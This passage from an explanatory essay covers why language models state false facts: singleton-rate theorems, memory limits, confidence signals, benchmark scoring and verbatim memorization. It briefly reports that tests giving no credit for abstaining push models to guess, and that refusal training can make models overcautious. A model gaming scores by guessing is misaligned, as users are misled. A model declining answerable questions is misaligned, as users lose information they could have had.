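Their argument connects generating statements with judging them. Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible false ones, with E much larger than V. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejecting the rest. The test for this judge is an equal mixture of valid statements, drawn from real text, and false statements picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

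false-statement rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − miscalibration

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so it must generate them at least 10% of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model gives about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid ones among them are few and each gets at most 1/E, so nearly all of that 10% goes to false statements. The model therefore makes false statements about 20% of the time, twice the judge's 10% error rate.

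Miscalibration here means only the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text. If there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down lowers the training loss, so ordinary pretraining tends to close it.

The argument covers any error that a model is bad at recognising, including miscounted letters. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where a judge has no pattern to go on, it leads back to the singleton rate. The new theorem also covers prompts and allows "I don't know" as an answer. A singleton is now a question that occurs exactly once with an answer in the training data. If N is the number of training examples and each question has at least m plausible wrong answers, then with 99% confidence

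false-answer rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

This version does work for birthdays but needs a lot of data. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a miscalibration of 0.05, the model gives a false birthday at least 13% of the time. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is only about 3%.

### What the singletons measure

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, "one expects base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts". The *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives one-off details as an example of facts that lead to unavoidable errors. A reader could easily conclude that the model gets those one-off facts wrong.

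Neither theorem implies this. The simple model that Kalai and Vempala describe has memorised every singleton and never misstates one. All its false statements come from the probability it reserves for facts it never saw. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many facts of the same kind are missing from the data.

The singleton rate predicts confabulation about bridges whose dates appear in no training document. The footbridge's date is one of these singletons, so it did appear, and the theorems give no reason for a model to get it wrong. If a model does get it wrong, more likely reasons are that it stored the date too weakly after one exposure or that the question didn't trigger recall. Forgetting adds to confabulation, since a model that has lost the footbridge's date can answer no better than one that never saw it. A real model should therefore confabulate more than a calibrated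 model with perfect memory.

### Changing the singleton rate on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by building training sets with different singleton rates. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own.

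As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise fits the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

Miao and Kearns then made some models less calibrated on purpose. In one set of runs they counted about 6% of the training records twice, which in some cases halved the share of false records. The extra counts made the models overconfident about those records and left less probability for unseen ones. Counting every record twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

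The researchers tried something similar with four older transformer models, fine-tuning them on invented biographies. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, the share of false statements fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a particular fact stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

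The result depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition late in training increased the share of false statements, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8 to 10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how repetition would affect them.

The figure also applies to free writing, where a model chooses its own subject. In that setting, a model can make fewer false statements just by returning more often to the biographies it saw repeatedly, a bias Miao and Kearns warn about. Someone who asks about the footbridge has already chosen the subject, and repeating other documents in training doesn't teach the model the footbridge's date.

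### Confident errors from limited memory

The theorems on singletons concern facts that never reached the model. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that confident false answers can arise even when the model has seen every fact. They assume that training is as good as possible and that the model should reject any statement it hasn't seen. With unlimited memory, such a model would make no mistakes, so any errors come from limited memory.

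Language models have been compared to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. One way to build a Bloom filter is to store a short code for each item in the set. Every item in the set then passes the check, but so does any other item that shares a stored code. Shorter codes save memory but let more wrong items through.

Guo and Li's model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1. They prove that when true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, the minimum memory per fact, in bits, is

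KL(scores of facts ‖ scores of non-facts)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. A model needs more memory to separate facts more sharply from falsehoods.

They then work out the best use of a fixed amount of memory when the penalty for a bad score is the logarithmic loss common in training. The best strategy gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero, but gives a fraction q of them the same high score as the facts. No statement gets a middling score, even if it is doubtful. This strategy takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

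With 10 bits per fact, the chance q that a false date scores as highly as the true one is 1 in 1,024. If the footbridge could have opened on any of about 73,000 days, about 71 false dates would match the true date's score. Reducing that to about one would take 16 bits, about as much memory as storing the date itself.

These false dates get the same confidence score as the true one, so any threshold high enough to reject them also rejects the true date. More generally, Guo and Li show that any rule for accepting or rejecting statements must balance accepting false statements against rejecting true ones and using more memory. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, a rule that accepts no false ones must either use unlimited memory or reject everything.

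Guo and Li's experiments broadly match the theory. They trained very small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models scored some strings outside the set as high as strings inside it, and they accepted more wrong strings when Guo and Li gave more weight to recognising the right ones. With about one parameter per string, the memory implied by the models' scores was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Fine-tuning a model with 2 billion parameters on random 13-digit numbers, or on real book identifiers, gave similar results, at 14 to 22% above the minimum.

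Because of memory limits, a model may have no internal sign that its answer is false, which makes it harder to rely on the model to say "I don't know". How far this applies to large models is less certain. The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate a billion-parameter model could hold more than 100 million 16-bit dates if it stored nothing else. Guo and Li argue that language and reasoning take up this space first because learning them reduces the training loss more, but they don't measure how much remains for isolated facts in a large model. They also trained their models on statements labelled true or false, whereas pretraining text has no such labels.

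### Abstention and predictable facts

The singleton theorems assume that a model is calibrated, and this is the easiest of their conditions to avoid. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never state a falsehood if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but most people who ask a question don't want a prediction of what somebody might write. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

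The theorems therefore apply to base models. Later training can reduce false statements but make the model less calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4 as an example. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining confabulation to tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that poor calibration alone doesn't prevent false statements. They keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop the assumption that the model is calibrated. The rate of false statements then depends on the innovation rate, which is how often the model makes a statement that wasn't in its training data. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates on one, it has no basis for choosing and almost certainly picks a false one. More training data doesn't help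 a model that keeps making new statements. In this setting, only a model that never goes beyond its training data can avoid false statements altogether.

Real facts are more predictable than this. The railway and the photograph, for example, make some dates for the footbridge much more likely than others. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem allows for some of this predictability. It lets some unseen statements be several times more likely than average, and one of the small terms grows in proportion. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the limit weakens as facts become more predictable, and that a model might invent fewer lunches for people who eat the same thing every day.

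Pages on the web are also not independent draws. If other sites reposted the footbridge article, its date would no longer look like a singleton, and the data would look more complete than it is. Deduplication can cause the opposite error by turning a fact that many people wrote about in similar words into an apparent singleton. A singleton rate taken from real training data therefore depends heavily on how the developers handled copies.

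The 2025 theorem assumes that users ask about each subject roughly as often as it appears in the training data. Someone who turns to a chatbot because a search engine found nothing is probably asking about something much rarer. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when this assumption fails.

The theorems are more useful for comparing kinds of fact than for predicting how often a particular chatbot will give false answers. A measured singleton rate of 20% doesn't mean that the chatbot will be wrong 20% of the time, but a model that always answers will confabulate much more about local history, where one-off facts are common, than about capital cities.

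### When an unseen statement is true

If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a model has almost no chance of saying anything both new and correct. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption to study scientific discovery. They suppose that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible without showing whether they are true. They call these statements the frontier, and each has a probability of being true between α and β.

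For every false statement a model makes on the frontier, it can then expect to make between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, it can expect one true statement for each false one. The odds are much worse for the footbridge's opening date. Even if the clues narrow the date to three years, a model that guessed the exact day would be wrong about 1,100 times for each time it was right. If it gave only the year, it would be right perhaps one time in three or four.

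Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that the singleton rate limits the expected rate of discovery from both sides. Apart from small terms,

α(1 − ρ)(MF − Mis) ≤ discovery rate ≤ β(MF + Mis)

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, with a singleton rate of 20%, a miscalibration of 0.05, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the discovery rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to 12.5%.

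Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, and counted a discovery when a model produced the exact formula of a material added to a public database after the training examples were collected. Discoveries rose steadily as that share increased. This pattern held for materials when the number of different combinations stayed fixed, and it also appeared when the models proposed changes to DNA sequences.

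On unseen materials from the same period as its training data, one of the models produced more false formulas along with more correct ones. Training for three or five passes over the second-stage data, instead of one, made the models less calibrated, and the link between one-off combinations and discoveries disappeared.

Chemistry has rules that carry over from one material to another, so unusual examples can teach a model about materials it hasn't seen and may help it propose new ones. Knowing when one footbridge opened is almost no help in predicting when another did, so more one-off examples won't help a model work out a bridge's opening date.

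## How a model can tell that it does not know

When someone asks when the Harrow Lane footbridge opened, a model may have retained a trace of the date in the newsletter, or it may only be guessing. Signals that can help distinguish these cases include the probability of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the confidence the model states, and activity inside the network that depends on whether a name is familiar. All of these signals are weaker for a fact that appeared once in training than for one that appeared often.

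### Probability and agreement

A model computes a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "14", then 0.5 to "May" and 0.6 to "1911", the probability of the full date is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%.

The probability a model assigns to an answer applies only to that exact wording. "May 14th, 1911" and "the second Sunday of May 1911" mean the same thing but split the probability, so either wording can have a low probability even when the date's total is fairly high. A worse problem for rare facts is that one exposure usually raises a date's probability too little to distinguish it from a guess, and limited memory can give some false dates the same score as the true one.

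Good calibration is of limited help on poorly documented subjects, because it describes an average over many answers. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of a large group of answers, and 70% of them are right. Four-fifths of the answers could concern well-documented subjects and be right 80% of the time, while the remaining fifth, on subjects such as local history, are right only 30% of the time. The model would still be calibrated overall, but its 70% confidence would be far too high for local history.

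Agreement is easy to measure. Software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning, which removes the problem of different wordings. In the simplest version, the entropy is

−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Ten identical dates give an entropy of 0, and ten different dates give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is confabulating.

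OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes an experiment in which several models answered each short factual question in the SimpleQA test 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right.

For the footbridge, though, agreement could mislead in either direction. In ten attempts, a model that only weakly remembers the newsletter might give the right date twice and eight different wrong dates. The entropy would be 2.16, barely below the maximum, and a detector would probably reject the right date along with the others. A model that confused the footbridge with a better-known bridge might give the same wrong date all ten times, for an entropy of 0.

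### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way as any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the share of such answers that are correct. When OpenAI tried this on its 2024 models, answers with higher stated confidence were correct more often, but every model was overconfident.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model gave to the reply "True". They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. That matters for rare facts because the training needs questions with checked answers, and few people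 have compiled those for facts such as the opening dates of footbridges.

### A familiar name with an unknown detail

Researchers can also look inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They can measure how active a feature is, as a number, as soon as the model has processed a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a film, song, city or sports player. Raising or lowering the activation of these features could make the assistant version refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent details about unknown ones.

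*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer questions are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers.

A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the particular detail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model couldn't match it to a paper.

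The same thing may have happened when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and none got either right. Kalai, a published computer scientist, is named in many documents, but far fewer give his dissertation's title.

A question about the footbridge could cause the opposite error. The bridge's name is obscure, so the model might decline to answer even if its weights hold the date. If the question were about a famous engineer who once attended the society's annual dinner, the familiar name might lead the model to invent the dinner's date. In both cases the feature responds to how familiar the subject is, whether or not the weights hold the requested fact.

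A detector trained to judge the answer itself avoids part of this problem. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of such detectors on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The models had trained on short factual statements, such as the name of a track on an album, each of which appeared once per pass over the data. They needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest error rate. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong, and every model got at least half of the unseen facts wrong.

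The detectors used the model's internal state to predict whether its answer was false. In early trials, they did better after the model had answered than when they had only the question. But the remaining errors of larger models were harder to detect, by a measure that combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This may be partly because larger models make fewer errors, so false alarms make up more of what a detector flags, even if it is just as good at telling true answers from false ones.

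### How assistant training weakens the signals

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning it on example questions with good answers. Suppose a developer includes the footbridge question with the answer "14 May 1911", but the base model never learned the date. Training then rewards the model for giving a specific date that nothing in its internal state supports. The model may learn this date, but it is also being trained to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer.

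In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sampled a model's answers to find out which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented much of this increase in errors. Kalai and colleagues note that error rates can fall at first.

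A developer could instead make "I don't know" the target answer for questions that the base model keeps getting wrong. But some of those questions will be about sole-source facts that the model has encoded but can't recall directly, and the training would teach it to answer "I don't know" to those too.

Test grading also discourages models from admitting ignorance. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, in which a language model grades answers on a scale, might give some. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess, regardless of its internal signals. Adding a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because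 guessing still has a higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

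This is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer in that case and abstain otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right about the footbridge can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90%, it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. A threshold of 0 removes the penalty and gives the usual right-or-wrong grading.

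Many earlier tests penalised errors without stating the size of the penalty. Stating the confidence threshold for answering lets the same model answer cautiously on one test and more freely on another, as a user might want. Testers can then compare its behaviour at several thresholds without reading its internal probabilities.

The rule doesn't supply p, however, so the model has to estimate it. A model that gives its answers a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 60% will answer every time. Its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but it will actually lose 0.6. Estimates of p are least reliable for rare facts.

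### How often current models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the net score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above 0.5.

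The company also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

The table shows accuracy and abstention separately for four models. Two of the figures for each model come from Artificial Analysis and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other figures are calculated from those two, so they are approximate. The last column shows the scores for the same answers with the penalty for a threshold of 0.75.

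| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but Gemini 4 Argon has the same net score despite answering far fewer questions. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Argon is far ahead. That comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, which might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had stated the heavier penalty.

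OpenAI's models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of an older set of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 51% of the questions it failed to get right. It therefore got about 19% of all the questions wrong and declined or partly answered about 18%. On the current questions, its hallucination rate was 50%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

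Models have improved a great deal on this test in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 understates the progress.

SimpleQA Verified penalises errors more lightly. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA after removing duplicates and correcting wrong answers in the key. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's official score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A guess therefore raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model scoring 60% gains by guessing if it is more than 30% sure.

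Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of the test, reports plain accuracy instead. When it gave models the questions without further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 it began telling models that the test was "a guessing game" with no penalty for errors. The models it retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%. Its current scores therefore show how much a model can recall when pushed to answer, but almost nothing about whether it would otherwise decline questions it can't answer.

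The large effect of a single added instruction also shows that declining is partly a matter of policy. Models that had declined could answer when asked to guess, though not necessarily correctly.

Neither test isolates facts with a single source. SimpleQA includes only questions for which two people independently found the same answer, which probably excludes much of what appears only in one obscure newsletter. A model's abstentions on these tests are therefore only a rough guide to how it behaves on questions about local history.

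### Confidence and the number of sources

The probability a model gives an answer depends on how often it saw the fact, how closely the question matches the wording it saw, the model's size and what it trained on afterward, so it doesn't show how many independent sources support the answer. A model might give the date 14 May 1911 a probability of 95% after training on one newsletter page that the developers repeated seven times. It might give another date only 30%, even though four independent records support it, because each record appeared once and none matched the question's wording.

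Repeated answers that agree do not corroborate each other, because they all rely on the same training source. If a date appeared only in one newsletter and the newsletter misprinted it, a model that had stored the date well would give the same wrong date each time with high confidence.

The figure in "I'm 95% sure" describes, at best, how often the model is right when it answers with that much confidence. A user may take it to mean that several records agree. To indicate how well supported a date is, the model needs some other evidence about its sources.

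### When declining costs the user more

Hron and colleagues point out that it is easy to lower a model's error rate by making it answer less, and they warn that training models to refuse when uncertain can make them too cautious. Too much caution does little harm with well-known facts, because the user can look elsewhere. But someone who asks about the footbridge may have no other way to learn the date, or even that a record exists.

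The threshold rule treats every right answer as equally valuable. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth v and an error costs c. The model should then answer when its chance of being right is greater than

c/(c + v)

With v = 1 and c = 3, this again gives a threshold of 75%. If the date is worth three times as much because the user can't find it elsewhere (v = 3), the threshold falls to 50%. But a false date is harder to catch when there is nothing to compare it with. If that makes an error three times as harmful (c = 9), the threshold returns to 75%.

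Scarcity alone therefore doesn't justify guessing. A better approach is to make errors less costly by changing the form of the answer. A model with a weak trace of the date could reply in any of these ways:

- "I think it opened on 14 May 1911, but I'm not certain."
- "It probably opened between 1909 and 1912."
- "I have a date of 14 May 1911 but can't confirm it. The local history society or newspapers from that month may have a record."

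The plain hedge keeps the date, which gives the user something to search for. But "not certain" could mean a 90% chance of being right or a 20% chance, and if a model attaches the phrase to every answer, users will soon ignore it.

A range is much more likely to be true than an exact date. Kalai and colleagues contrast an overconfident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which would have correctly answered the question about Kalai's birthday. For the footbridge, the model could support its range with the opening of the railway and the 1912 photograph, even if it had never trained on the newsletter. A range is the best reply when the model has only those clues. If it also has a trace of the date, the range omits the one detail that only the newsletter supplied. Ranges work only for things like dates and quantities, so they would not help if the user asked who designed the bridge.

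With the pointer, the model still gives the date, and the user can check it. In the calculation above, if the user checks before relying on the date, the penalty for an error might fall from 9 back to 3, and the threshold from 75% to 50%. Below that threshold, the model could leave out the date and still suggest where to look, which is more useful than "I don't know" alone.

A model can also be wrong about where the user should look. It needs only general knowledge of who keeps such records to suggest a local history society or a newspaper archive. But the issue and page number of a newsletter are another rare fact, which the model may invent as readily as the date. An invented reference would waste the user's time and make a false date look better supported than it is.

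## When the document's own words come back

A model trained on the society's newsletter might reproduce the newsletter's sentences as well as the date the footbridge opened. Verbatim memorization is the ability to repeat training text word for word, which differs from knowing the facts in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li's model could recite biographies but couldn't answer questions about them. A model can also give the right date in its own words without being able to recite the newsletter.

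### Measuring word-for-word memory

Researchers usually show a model the beginning of a training text and compute the probability that the model will continue with exactly the original words. They multiply the probabilities of the individual tokens, as with a short answer. The passage is usually 50 tokens long, or about 40 words. If a model gives every token a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 50% per token, the probability is about one in a million billion.

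Even a high probability doesn't prove that the model remembers the text, because some texts are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training texts with similar texts that the model never saw. Suppose researchers score 999 unseen newsletter articles and accept a false-alarm rate of 1%. They conclude that the model memorized the footbridge article only if that article scores higher than the tenth-highest of the 999. If the model had never seen the footbridge article either, the article would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top ten only 1% of the time.

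Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ends. Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model got the next 10 tokens exactly right for 7.54% of the training passages. It did the same for 1.84% of the unseen passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. Over 50 tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and only one unseen passage, which turned out to contain text from the model's training data.

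Long passages are better evidence of memorization, even though exact matches are rarer. When the researchers used the full probabilities and set the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% for both lengths, they found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. The test limits false alarms but not misses, so a text that scores below the threshold may still have been memorized.

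A model can also memorize text that users would never see it produce. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. By this comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages had a probability of around 10⁻²¹, so producing one at a thousand attempts per second would probably take several times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and a model would produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

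### Text that a model saw once

One exposure usually raises a passage's probability far too little for a model to recite it. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. Over 50 tokens, that adds 1.1 nats, which triples the passage's probability. If the model had given every token a probability of 1 in 10, the passage would go from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Even 32 exposures, with a total gain of 0.73 nats per token, would raise it only to about 7 × 10⁻³⁵. A four-token date needs a much smaller total gain, so a model can learn the date long before it can recite the article.

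In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition by inserting book passages, made-up biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from zero to 256 times. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. A sentence in one newsletter makes up a far smaller share of a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

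The models also forgot texts that stopped appearing, so Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training. The evidence on timing is mixed. Banaei and colleagues found that documents seen early and late in training finished with similar gains. *Apertus* (2025), the technical account of two open models, reports signs that book passages inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens of training left a stronger trace than those inserted during the next 3 trillion.

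*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated text memorized about a tenth as much as models trained on the original text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and found that deduplication did not reduce memorization of passages that had originally appeared more than about 100 times, which suggests that some copies had escaped removal. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, argues that researchers have overrated the danger of exact copying, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times.

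It is hard to establish that a text appeared so few times. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that near-copies with small differences also contribute to memorization. In the Pile, a widely used training collection, a tenth of the sequences that occurred exactly 32 times had more than 32 additional near-copies, which a count of exact copies would miss.

Near-copies may also explain a result in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). The researchers chose 1,000 passages that a model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model, which could still complete a significant fraction of the passages word for word. Some researchers conclude from such results that exact reproduction is poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that these experiments overlook near-copies left in the training data, and that a proper comparison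 with unseen text would still separate memory from prediction.

### Recitation and recollection

Some of the text that language models memorize is rare in their training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that the Pythia family of open models could reproduce into three groups. Recitation covers text with many copies, such as software licences and Bible verses. Reconstruction covers counting sequences and repeated phrases, which a model can complete from the pattern alone. Recollection covers text that has few copies and follows no simple pattern.

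Recitation accounted for most of the memorized text at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized passages in a model with 70 million parameters to 11.3% in one with 12 billion. Many of the recollected passages were legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that these were slight variants of common passages, such as a verse in an unusual translation, so a model that had memorized the common version would have only a few words left to learn.

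*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence. In nearly all its comparisons, the passages that models memorized during fine-tuning shared more short runs of words with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages did.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why models need many copies of some texts to memorize them but not of others. They called a memorized passage recited if it occurred more than five times in training and recollected if it occurred up to five times. For each passage, they estimated the direction of weight change that would make it more likely and compared this with the changes that training made. On their scale, 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means training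 makes the passage less likely.

In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, training on a passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for passages the model hadn't memorized. Training on other text scored below zero for recited passages and close to zero for recollected ones. Other text therefore kept overwriting the recited passages, and repeated copies restored them. The recollected passages depended on changes that other training mostly didn't undo, so they could last without further copies.

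Other training also interfered little with the rare passages that the model hadn't memorized, so a lack of interference isn't enough for a passage to be memorized. Training on the passage must also move the weights in an unusually helpful direction, and it isn't clear which texts have this property. The study covered only 32 passages in each group, and the researchers simulated the training steps from saved versions of the models.

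The footbridge article is ordinary prose, with no common version for a model to build on, so a model is unlikely to recollect it after one exposure. It is much more likely to recite the notice about the society that appears in every issue.

### How often models copy unprompted

A test that supplies the opening of a training document shows what a model can reproduce, but most users don't have the document. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often base models copy training text in other situations. They tested Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They collected 10,000 outputs in each setting and searched the complete training data for matching passages of at least 50 tokens. The "one copy" columns count only passages whose first 50 tokens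 occur exactly once in the training data.

| What the model received | Comma, any long match | Comma, one copy | OLMo 3, any long match | OLMo 3, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% | 6.6% | 41.4% | 0.4% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| A new sentence close to the training topics | 2.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| The opening of a training document | 13.6% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.4% |

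Models seldom copied long passages when prompted with ordinary sentences, and they copied passages with only one exact copy in the training data even less often. They copied more when given no input than when given the opening of a training document. Most of what they produced without input was standard text, such as licences, code and templates.

Comma's figures of 5.1% and 6.6% don't show that it had memorized unique prose, though they seem to conflict with the small effect of a single exposure. A licence that names a particular project can occur once in that exact form and thousands of times with other names. The low figures for OLMo 3 are misleading in the other direction. Barmina and colleagues warn that copies in its training data are often near-duplicate documents stored side by side, so few long passages have just one copy. When they counted passages with fewer than ten copies, OLMo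 3's share with no input rose from 0.4% to 30%.

They didn't test prompts that mention a document's subject, title or author without quoting it, which is the case closest to a question about the footbridge. They also didn't test assistants, whose further training could make copying more or less common.

### When exact wording matters in law

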